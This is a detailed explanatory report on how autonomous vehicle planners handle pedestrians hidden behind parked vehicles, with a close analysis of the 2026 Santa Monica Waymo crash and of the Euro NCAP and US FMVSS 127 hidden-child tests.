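| Always stops first | 96%, 35 s | 96%, 29 s | 98%, 25 s |
| Phantom pedestrians | 94%, 38 s | 90%, 29 s | 82%, 28 s |
| TransFuser (learned) | 53%, 34 s | 70%, 19 s | 80%, 8 s |
| Holds a set speed | 100%, 33 s | 74%, 9 s | 90%, 15 s |

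The planner with a risk limit was faster than every cautious alternative and about as safe. However, the planner that "brakes at any risk" is a crude comparison, because it brakes in the same short burst however small the risk. Fifty runs are also too few to distinguish 98% from 100%.

The 90% limit is a bigger problem because it allows a collision in one pass out of ten. Pedestrians appeared every few seconds in this simulation, so the figure does not apply directly to a real street, but a public road would still need a far stricter limit. A developer would need about 300,000 passes without a collision to show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that the risk is below one in 100,000 passes (calculated for this report).

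The phantom-pedestrian planner allowed for people walking at 1 m/s, and nobody walked faster, so it should not have hit anyone. It still had collisions in 6% to 18% of runs because its model of how the car brakes and accelerates was slightly wrong.

### Weighing the harm

A planner can limit how badly a hidden person might be hurt, instead of ruling out any contact. *Overcoming Blind Spots* (Moller, Trauth and Betz, 2024) describes software that places phantom pedestrians behind parked vehicles and around corners, and phantom cyclists and cars behind moving traffic. The phantom pedestrians walk straight across the autonomous vehicle's path at a constant speed.

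For each planned path, the software calculates the probability *p* of hitting each phantom and the harm *H*, the estimated chance that a collision at that speed and angle would cause a severe injury. The path's risk is the largest value of *p* × *H* among the phantoms. The planner rejects a path if its risk, harm or probability of collision exceeds a set limit. The software calculates *p* as if the phantom exists, so the risk doesn't account for how likely it is that anyone is there.

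A planner can also limit the braking a path would require, as a share of the car's maximum. The next table gives results for a road lined with parked vehicles.

| Limit | Lowest speed | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 km/h | yes |
| Required braking up to 30% of maximum | 10.9 km/h | yes |
| Required braking up to 20% | 5.7 km/h | no |
| Harm up to 0.2 | 13.5 km/h | yes |
| Harm up to 0.1 | 2.7 km/h | no |

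A harm limit allows contact at a low enough speed, so a collision does not mean that the planner broke its rule. The result is very sensitive to the limit. Halving the permitted harm from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the lowest speed from a jogging pace to well below walking pace. Moller and colleagues acknowledge that no single limit suits every situation and leave the choice of limits to future work.

### Do learned planners slow down by themselves?

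Many newer planners learn from recorded driving instead of following written rules. Human drivers often slow beside a row of parked vans, but the 2026 tests suggest that models trained to imitate them usually do not learn this habit.

Luo and colleagues tested three learned planners on scenes in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle. They scored how much each planner slowed before the pedestrian became visible, on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which combine camera images with a language model, scored 0.100 and 0.297. LAW scored 1.000, but only because it stalled everywhere, even when no pedestrian was present.

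The researchers then trained the planners on examples from the rule-based driver described earlier, focusing on the cases each planner still failed. After five rounds, the share of collision-free results rose from 26% to 58% for AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive. Nearly all the gain came from slowing in advance. Both planners remained poor at braking harder once the pedestrian appeared.

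The training also had to include the same scenes with nobody behind the parked vehicle. When the researchers left these out, ReCogDrive avoided collisions in 94% of cases, but it braked indiscriminately and made only a third as much progress on empty roads. A low collision rate alone therefore doesn't show that a planner is useful.

On a test track with a pedestrian dummy, a real car controlled by ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five runs before the training and four of five after it. Its typical speed when the dummy appeared fell from 14 to 10 km/h. Further training in a simulator that responded to the planner's own driving raised its rate of safe passes in the simulator from 43% to 86%, but on the track that version passed safely in only two of five runs. Five runs are very few, but the result is a reason not to rely on gains measured in simulation.

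*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserted hidden road users into recorded traffic and searched 1,316 possible manoeuvres for one that would avoid a collision. The table covers 61 pedestrian tests in which the search found a safe manoeuvre only if the car acted before the pedestrian came into view. The last column shows how far each planner drove in four seconds when no pedestrian was present.

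| Planner | Collisions, view blocked | Collisions, obstacles transparent | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 7% | 41 m |
| Rule-based, slower | 12% | 3% | 24 m |
| Rule-based, with phantoms | 24% | 7% | 17 m |
| PDM-Closed, compares several paths | 84% | 54% | 41 m |
| LatentDriver, learned | 74% | 74% | 46 m |

The first row shows 100% because the researchers built the tests around a car that drives the same way. LatentDriver drove the furthest and hit the pedestrian in about three quarters of the tests. Making the obstacles transparent did not help it, probably because its input covers only a limited area around the car.

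The planner with phantoms did worse than one that simply drove slowly, in both collisions and distance. The usefulness of phantoms therefore depends on the rules for placing and moving them. The slow planner's result, however, overstates how safely it responded. Only 6% of its runs met the paper's stricter standard for a safe response, which excludes runs where the car arrived too late to meet the pedestrian.

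Some crashes involving blocked views can still be avoided after the hidden road user appears. In tests with all types of road user, PDM-Closed had 56 collisions that did not occur when the obstacles were transparent. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the road user came into view. Ma and colleagues then trained LatentDriver further on a mix of such manoeuvres and ordinary driving records. In tests where a late response could still prevent a collision, this version hit the hidden road user 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the original and 78% for a version trained further on ordinary records alone. However, it drove 12.7 m less in eight seconds on clear roads than the version trained further on ordinary records alone, and touched other road users more often.

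### Remembering what was in view

A planner can rule out many phantoms if it remembers which areas were recently empty. Let *H*ₜ be all the places where an undetected person could be at time *t*, and *V*ₜ the area in view. Then

*H*ₜ = (*H*ₜ₋₁ enlarged by possible movement) without *V*ₜ

The area where a hidden person could be grows over time, because that person could be moving, and shrinks as the sensors scan it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* uses this kind of update for hidden vehicles.

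A planner that keeps a record of recent observations can rule out some hidden pedestrians. Suppose a moving truck blocks a car's view of a pavement where, a moment earlier, nobody was within 5 m of the car's path. After one second, someone walking at 2 m/s could be no closer than 3 m and would need another 1.5 seconds to reach the path. A planner without this memory would have to assume a phantom pedestrian at the edge of the truck. If the truck were 1 m from the path, the phantom could reach it in half a second (an original calculation). Orzechowski and colleagues' planner had no such memory, and in one test it slowed for a lane that had been partly visible until another vehicle blocked the view.

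Like the tracking system by Papais et al., this memory does not help with someone who was already hidden when the vehicle arrived, such as a worker behind a container stack or a child behind a row of parked vans.

### Moving to see more

The planner can also choose a position in the lane with a better view. *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles* (Narksri, 2022) describes a planner that uses three-dimensional maps to calculate how much of the relevant road is visible from different positions across a lane, and weighs this against other criteria for each path. In simulated traffic, the car detected hidden vehicles earlier in most cases than one that ignored visibility.

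With pedestrians, moving away from the obstacle also raises the safe speed because it increases the clearance. But a narrow street may have little space to spare, and oncoming traffic may need that space.

Creeping forward helps when there is no room to move sideways. In the earlier container example, a sensor 5 m before the corner covers a strip 40 cm wide behind the stack's edge, which widens to 1 m when the sensor is 2 m before the corner. But if the sensor is mounted 2 m behind the front bumper, the bumper has already reached the corner by then. A sensor at the very front gives the same view while the bumper is still 2 m back, so it is much better for edging past an obstacle (an original calculation).

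### When caution brings the vehicle to a halt

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it may leave the vehicle stuck. At a blind junction of two narrow roads, Narksri's baseline planner assumed that a hidden vehicle was always approaching at high speed, so its own vehicle stopped before the junction and waited indefinitely. Waiting could not improve the view because walls were blocking it.

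Narksri solved this deadlock with a model in which a hidden driver approaching the junction may slow down on seeing the front of the car. Narksri built the model after analysing 232 junction crossings by 18 human drivers. With it, the car edged out and crossed. The model is realistic for drivers, but it makes the car's safety depend partly on how someone else reacts. A port worker who sees a truck's bumper emerge from behind a stack will probably stop, but a child chasing a ball may not.

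Caution can also delay a vehicle that keeps moving. In *Safety of Automated Driving in Mixed-Traffic Urban Areas*, Pauwels (2021) simulated driverless delivery vehicles in a Rotterdam district. The vehicles drove as if another vehicle might appear at the edge of their view, an approach Pauwels calls "perfectly safe" but very conservative. Keeping the areas around junctions clear of obstructions reduced the vehicles' lost time by 3.0%, and radio links reduced it by 6.3% to 7.9%.

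These savings are smaller than the total delay caused by the caution, because the measures did not remove every blind spot. Pedestrians were also slightly less safe in all of these simulated cases. Lowering the speed limit on some lanes made everyone safer, but it delayed all traffic, and Pauwels warns that such delays may provoke dangerous behaviour.

Some of the discomfort comes from poor timing and can be fixed without reducing safety. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* compares two planners that both guarantee that the car can stop before reaching a stationary vehicle hidden behind a crest. In the first, a safety check overrides an ordinary planner. For two seconds, the ordinary planner doesn't account for the crest. The car then brakes hard, whether or not anything is there, and accelerates sharply until the check intervenes again.

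The second planner builds a tree of possible speeds over the next five seconds and predicts what the sensors would see at each point. It keeps a branch only if the car could still stop, whatever came into view, then picks the smoothest branch that stays close to the desired speed. The car slows gradually before the crest and needs no emergency braking if the road is clear. This smoother ride is no less safe, because both cars must be down to about 41 km/h when they can see only 15 m ahead (calculated for this report from the paper's braking limit).

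Braking earlier cannot help where the strict limit on speed is close to zero, such as beside a van with half a metre of clearance. The vehicle must gain clearance or a better view, accept some risk, or crawl. A planner that allows risk or harm up to a set limit keeps traffic moving, but it cannot guarantee that the vehicle will avoid every collision.

### What the guarantees assume

Any guarantee that a vehicle will never hit a hidden person depends on conditions. The table lists these conditions for the planners above that offer some form of guarantee.

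| Planner | Hidden road users covered | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Orzechowski and colleagues | Vehicles at up to 110% of the speed limit | Perfect detection of everything in view |
| *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* | Vehicles at up to 72 km/h | Perfect detection of everything in view |
| vom Dorff and colleagues | Pedestrians at up to the assumed speed, and never faster than the car | Perfect detection; the monitor must reject unsafe paths |
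| Phantom planner in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* | Pedestrians at up to 1 m/s | An exact model of the car's motion |
| Risk limit in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* | Pedestrians who behave as in its simulations | A tolerated risk of 5% or 10% |

The first two methods could include pedestrians, but their tests did not. To cover pedestrians, their guarantees would also need to assume a maximum pedestrian speed. Thornton's method, Moller and colleagues' method, and the learned planners have no such guarantee.

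The assumed speed matters most for children. A planner that assumes hidden pedestrians move at 1 m/s for 1.5 seconds allows for 1.5 m of movement, but a child running at 2.8 m/s covers 4.2 m in that time. Raising the assumed speed to 2.8 m/s would account for the child, but in the parking garage every combination that let phantoms spread 3 m or more was critical or hazardous. To allow for running children there, the car would have to drive more slowly so that it needed less time to stop.

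## What does the Santa Monica crash show about speed near a blind spot?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from behind a stopped SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit her harder, and critics replied that a careful driver would have slowed down before she appeared. Both could be right, because the car could have reacted faster than a human would once she appeared and still have approached too fast.

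### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It is preliminary, but it draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, on the side away from the Waymo. She went round the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the road behind the one ahead of it, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a large SUV.

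The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had crossed almost the full width of the car. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. The NTSB says she reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, while the police statement quoted by WRGA News (2026) calls the crash a "non-injury collision".

The SUV was almost certainly waiting in traffic, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, described it as double-parked. That description appears in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened NHTSA's investigation. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, to the Waymo's left, and a pedestrian emerging from behind an SUV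 in that lane. The reproduced report has the same number, 30270-13850, as the one NHTSA cites. The NTSB's account agrees with Waymo's.

A ban on parking near crosswalks would not have removed it. The scene is closer to the standing queue that Zhu and colleagues simulated.

The speed limit also caused confusion. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* accuses the car of speeding because the limit outside the school was 15 mph. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph (40 km/h) school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of the 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, in the 15 mph zone. That is possible, but the NTSB gives no speed for that stretch. A car leaving the 15 mph zone at the limit could also have reached 17 mph before the girl appeared by accelerating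 at about 1 m/s², an ordinary rate (original calculation).

The weather was clear and the road dry. NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car's sensors may not have had them all in view, but the map alone would have been enough for the planner to identify that the car was beside a school at drop-off time.

### The human driver in Waymo's comparison

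Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

Waymo calls the model NIEON because it represents a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The simulated human starts with the same position and speed as the Waymo. An analyst marks when another road user first does something surprising and when the need to act has become clear. A formula fitted to recordings of real drivers converts the time between those two moments into a response time, which is shorter when the danger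 develops faster.

The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration rising by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches 8.3 m/s² a little under 0.3 seconds later. The software also simulates swerving to each side while braking. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, say that Waymo uses the best of the three outcomes as its benchmark, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

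The model sets a demanding standard for reactions because it is always attentive, which Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge no human is. They ran it on 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and it avoided 10 collisions, while Waymo's software avoided 12. When Waymo tests its software before release, it makes the benchmark harder to beat by giving the simulated human a faster response for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

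The model does not test how a driver approaches the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish collision avoidance, which is emergency braking or steering once a conflict has begun, from conflict avoidance, which is everything a driver does beforehand to stay out of trouble, including "managing occlusions" and keeping to the speed limit. The simulated human's conflict avoidance is copied from the Waymo.

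The 14 mph figure is therefore for a simulated human who also passed the Suburban at 17 mph. If the Waymo had slowed to 10 mph beforehand, the simulated human would have too. This kind of comparison can't be used to credit developers for making their cars more cautious near blind spots, or to penalise those that don't.

The NIEON model also depends on what the driver expects. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) explains that it starts timing the response when something violates the driver's initial expectation. A parent who has just watched three children get out of cars in the same queue may expect a fourth and already have a foot over the brake.

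Waymo's post does not give the response time it used or the distance at which the girl appeared, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 14 mph figure. If both drivers braked at 7 m/s², a human who started braking 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 mph (an original calculation). The figure is plausible, because a computer could well react that much faster than an attentive person.

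### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the comparison leaves out the most important part. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the right standard is a careful and competent human who adjusts to apparent risks. Such a driver would know that children come out from between stopped cars at drop-off time, and would slow down before one appeared. Waymo said the girl entered the road "suddenly", and Koopman asks how else a pedestrian could appear from behind an SUV.

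He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Fast reactions evidently do not make up for poor judgment about when to slow down.

Waymo's researchers draw the same distinction as Koopman in their own paper, so it is hard to see how the company could reject it. Scanlon and colleagues write that the most effective drivers anticipate possible collisions and act early to keep conflicts from developing.

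He contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit and brakes only when a collision is imminent. That part of his criticism looks weaker now, because the NTSB reported about a month later that the car was travelling 8 mph below the limit. But the car was only about four vehicle lengths past a junction, so it may still have been accelerating. The NTSB doesn't say whether it had slowed for the queue, was holding a steady speed or was speeding up. Knowing that would tell us more about its caution than the 17 mph figure does. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which might show which it was.

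Koopman compares the crash with one six days earlier, in which a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit the opening door of a parked car and may have slightly injured the driver's hand. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. The case has little to do with occlusion, because nobody ran out from behind anything, but it also raises the question of whether the robotaxi should have approached more cautiously. A careful driver who noticed someone sitting in the parked car might have slowed or moved over, though Koopman does not know whether anyone was visible beforehand.

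### How people actually drive past schools

The best reply to Koopman is that the careful driver he describes may be uncommon. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets says she regards speeding and distracted human drivers as the most persistent threat to children there. A writer at The Autopian, a car website, thinks a human would probably have hit the girl too.

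Measured speeds on 24th Street at drop-off time would help, but nobody appears to have published any. The writer at College Towns visited the school on a Saturday and found stop signs about 50 yards apart, which made it difficult to reach even 20 mph. He thought cars should only creep past at drop-off, but that doesn't show whether the parents in that queue usually pass at 10 mph or 20.

Koopman also does not name a speed. This omission matters because the strict limit from the earlier formula can fall to walking pace beside a line of stopped vehicles, and hardly anyone drives that slowly. If he means 12 mph, his standard would still allow some collisions.

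Even so, the reply mostly changes the standard from a careful driver to a typical one. Comparing Waymos with typical drivers helps show whether replacing human drivers would make a street safer, but it is a poor guide to how Waymo should program its cars. Parents who hurry past a school may be late or distracted, and persuading thousands of them to slow down is difficult, whereas Waymo can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with a software update.

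### Would a slower car have stopped?

When a vehicle brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, it loses the same amount from the *square* of its speed, whatever speed it started at. From Waymo's two figures, that amount is

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

and the square root of 253 is 15.9. With the same braking distance and deceleration, a car travelling at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. On these figures, about 1 mph made the difference between a collision and a near miss. (Both speeds are rounded, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about 15 to 17 mph.)

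A slightly fuller calculation includes reaction times. If the Waymo braked at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, as assumed in the earlier tables, the girl appeared when the car was 5.9 m from the point of impact. With a 0.6-second delay, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 14 mph, which matches Waymo's figure for a human driver. The table gives the impact speed in mph for each driver at different approach speeds.

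| Approach speed | Waymo, girl appears at 5.9 m | Attentive human, girl appears at 5.9 m | Waymo, girl appears at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 21 | 25 | 23 |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 13 | 19 | 18 |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | stops | 10 | 13 |
| 12 mph (19 km/h) | stops | stops | 10 |

The comparison supports both sides. At the same approach speed, the Waymo always does at least as well as the human, and a human driving at the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit the girl before the brakes took effect. But a human approaching at 12 mph would have stopped in time, while the Waymo at 17 mph did not, so driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than reacting 0.3 seconds faster.

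All of these figures are original calculations. The middle two columns assume the girl was 5.9 m ahead of the car at every approach speed, which is a serious weakness because a slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out. If the Waymo had driven the previous 30 m at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have been about 3.5 m further back and could have stopped easily. If it had also left the school a little earlier, she might have appeared when it was only 3 m away, and it would have hit her despite the lower speed.

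This is why a single crash is a poor test of a speed. A planner can't predict when a child will step out, so it has to account for the worst moment as well as the one that happened. The last column calculates that worst case with the formula from the section on safe speed. It assumes the girl ran at 2.8 m/s and the clearance between the Suburban and the Waymo was 1.2 m. Neither agency has published either figure, but together they put her at the Waymo's right headlight one second after she appeared, which fits the NTSB's account.

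On those assumptions, a child who stepped out at the worst moment would have been hit at 15 mph (24 km/h). Monfort and Mueller estimate that people aged 16 and over have a 10% risk of serious injury at that speed. The timing therefore helped the girl, as did the car's reactions. In Waymo's own tests, Kusano and colleagues count a simulated collision as a serious-injury event if the predicted risk is at least 1.5% for a child, or 10% for other pedestrians. The worst case at 17 mph would probably count as a serious-injury event for a child.

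Slowing to 15 mph would have prevented this particular crash but would have lowered the worst-case impact speed only from 15 to 13 mph. The car would have had to pass the queue at about 4 mph (6 km/h) to rule out hitting a running child at that clearance. At 10 mph, the worst impact would have been at about 8 mph, and the car would have taken less than three seconds longer to cover the 30 m beside the queue. That delay seems small outside a school at drop-off time, though it would be harder to justify beside every queue in the city.

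### What the fleet's record can show

Waymo's record with pedestrians is good overall. Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that in more than 220 million miles across five cities, the company's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers on comparable roads.

Such percentages are based on a small number of crashes. An earlier version of Waymo's safety data page gives a 92% reduction, or 48 fewer crashes, which implies about four crashes compared with the 52 predicted by the human benchmark. These totals do not separate hidden pedestrians from those in plain view.

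A rough estimate suggests that Waymo's cars probably injure fewer hidden pedestrians than average human drivers do. In the German analysis that Palffy and colleagues cite, 26% of accidents with crossing pedestrians involved some occlusion. If the same share applied to the 52 expected crashes, human drivers would have injured about 14 pedestrians who were at least partly hidden. Even if all four of Waymo's crashes involved hidden pedestrians, that is far fewer than 14 (an original calculation). The share may differ in American cities, but it would have to be much lower to reverse the result.

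This does not answer Koopman, who is asking about a careful driver, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Injury counts also don't measure how fast the cars pass blind spots. A fleet with excellent reactions could take too many risks beside stopped traffic for a long time before a child stepped out at the worst moment. To measure that risk, researchers would need to know how fast the cars pass queues and parked vans, how much clearance they leave, and how often they brake hard for someone who has just come into view. Waymo's cars record the sensor data needed for this, and near misses would give researchers far more cases to study than four injuries.

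### The two investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time, with children present. It expects to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. The main question is therefore about the car's approach, which Waymo's human-driver model leaves out.

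NHTSA has since asked Waymo how often each vehicle has driven through a school zone or stopped in one for a passenger, and how the company maps the zones and determines their speed limits. The figures for each vehicle are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, perhaps because the company supplied them confidentially.

The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Newton writes that the agency concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the preliminary account contains no such finding and describes all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. A separate recall query, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

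If NHTSA decides that the car was not cautious enough, developers will want to know what speed would have been cautious enough. They can't rely on the posted limit of 25 mph, because at that speed even a car with the Waymo's reactions would have hit the girl at about 21 mph.

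## How do official tests and rules deal with hidden pedestrians?

Safety testers in Europe and the United States use a child dummy that comes out from behind parked vehicles. The tester sets the car's speed in each test, and the car only has to react. Laws on automated driving come closer to regulating how a car approaches a place where its view is blocked, but mostly in general terms, without specifying a speed.

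### The European test

Euro NCAP is a voluntary programme that rates new cars. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the test car drives at 10 to 60 km/h past a parked small SUV and then a parked family car, and a child dummy crosses from just beyond the second car. In several versions of the test, according to Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the test car passes 1 m from the SUV, the parked cars stand 1 m apart, and the dummy crosses 1 m beyond the front of the family car. The protocol describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), an ordinary walking pace.

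The tester times the dummy so that, if the car never braked, it would hit the child a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across its front. With the braking and delay used in the earlier tables (7 m/s² and 0.3 seconds), a car 1.8 m wide could stop in time from about 37, 54 and 70 km/h respectively. A child who reached the near edge of the car just as its front arrived would be harder to avoid. The highest safe speed would then be 21 km/h, and the protocol has no such case. (These are original calculations. They assume that the dummy comes into view as it draws level with the sides of the parked cars.)

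A car can earn part of the score even if it hits the dummy. At a test speed of 60 km/h, avoiding contact earns full marks, an impact at up to 10 km/h earns 75%, one at up to 20 km/h earns 50%, and one at up to 30 km/h earns 25%. Carmakers predict the result for each combination of speed and impact point, by day and by night. The laboratory then checks five randomly chosen combinations by day and five by night. If a car fails one of these checks, the carmaker can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

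The hidden-child test is worth up to 2.5 points, twice as much as the test in which an adult crosses in plain view from the same side. It is still a small part of the rating. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance.

The 2026 rules, which ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) calls the programme's biggest overhaul in over a decade, also give points to cars that cope with variations on the standard layout. The child may start closer to the road, walk out between the two parked cars, or emerge from in front of the SUV instead of the lower family car. In another variation the child moves at 8 km/h, and the car passes as long as its result stays out of the lowest band. These variations are sensible, but the incentive is tiny because ten types share a quarter of a point.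 A carmaker gains only 0.025 points for handling changes in the child's speed.

### The American test

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). AEB brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not responded. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes an obstructed-child test, in which a child dummy crosses from the right at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles while the test car travels at up to 50 km/h in daylight.

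NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires that the car not touch the test dummy. Carmakers had asked the regulator to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. The regulator refused both requests and a petition to include V2X radio.

NHTSA did agree to correct the layout. The original rule put the parked vehicles nominally 1 m from the side of the test car. The carmakers' association calculated that a car 1.57 m wide would have about 0.35 seconds to identify the child and start braking, or only 0.15 seconds if every permitted error in position shortened that time. NHTSA confirmed the problem, and for cars up to 2.05 m wide, the parked vehicles now stand at least 2.2 m from the line that the middle of the test car follows.

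With the association's braking figures, the new layout gives the car about 0.65 seconds, nearly twice the original nominal time (calculated for this report). The narrow car gained the extra time from about 40 cm of added clearance, with no improvement to its sensors or brakes. A pass therefore shows that a car can cope with one particular gap, but it is much weaker evidence that the car could cope with a van parked half a metre closer.

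### A deadline that may move

Large carmakers have to comply with FMVSS 127 by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay both deadlines by two years. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound settled. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

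The standard also faces a court challenge. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked a federal appeals court to review it. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

NHTSA has become less optimistic about AEB since 2024. That year it told carmakers that the technology was improving fast, and cited IIHS tests in which the share of cars that always avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. In 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA bases this on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Both statements could be true,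 since a parked car in daylight is an easier target than a pedestrian at night.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The group said the decision was confusing because the government is also speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The objection has some merit, though a driverless car can avoid needing an emergency stop by slowing down earlier, and FMVSS 127 does not test that.

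NHTSA's summary of the 2025 results does not separate hidden pedestrians from visible ones. The American Automobile Association compared the two in an older test of four 2019 models at 20 mph (32 km/h) in daylight. The cars hit an adult dummy crossing in the open in 60% of runs, and a child dummy coming out from between two parked cars in 89%. Current cars should do much better, but the comparison shows how much a result for visible pedestrians alone could understate the risk to hidden ones.

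### A test with nobody behind the parked car

These tests suit driver assistance, because a human chooses the speed and the system intervenes at the end. A driverless car sets its own speed, and holding it at 50 km/h until the dummy appears would prevent it from slowing down in advance, which is the behaviour that matters most. A planner that always slows beside parked cars would get the same result as one that never does.

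A test of how a car approaches a blocked view could keep the parked cars but remove the dummy. The car would drive itself down the street while the tester recorded its speed and clearance at every point. The tester would use the car's braking and response delay, measured in an ordinary AEB test, to calculate how fast it would have hit a child who stepped out at the worst moment.

The table shows how this could work with a clearance of 1 m and the same braking and delay as before. The figures are this report's own calculations. The colours are the ones Euro NCAP uses for impact speeds in a 60 km/h test, applied here at every speed so that the results are comparable.

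| Speed past the parked cars | Worst impact, child at 5 km/h | Worst impact, child at 8 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | none (green) | 16 km/h (orange) |
| 25 km/h | 10 km/h (yellow) | 21 km/h (brown) |
| 30 km/h | 16 km/h (orange) | 26 km/h (brown) |
| 40 km/h | 27 km/h (brown) | 36 km/h (red) |
| 50 km/h | 38 km/h (red) | 46 km/h (red) |

A developer could pass this test with a car that drives very slowly everywhere, so the tester would also need to score travel time in runs on the same street without the parked cars. The tester should move the parked cars between runs and occasionally make a dummy appear, so that a developer cannot tune the car to recognise the test.

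The hardest part would be agreeing on a pass mark. Testers could inform that choice by sending attentive human drivers down the same street and recording their speeds. The results would also help define "careful and competent driver", a phrase that several of the laws below depend on.

The existing programmes could include such a test. Euro NCAP already accepts simulation results backed by spot checks on a track, and NHTSA plans to seek public comment on how to assess the driving behaviour of automated vehicles.

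### What the law asks of an automated vehicle

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. It requires the system to avoid hitting an "unobstructed crossing pedestrian", so the requirement does not cover hidden pedestrians. This is reasonable on a motorway but does not help on a street with parked vans. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A safety case can cover blind spots if the assessor asks about them.

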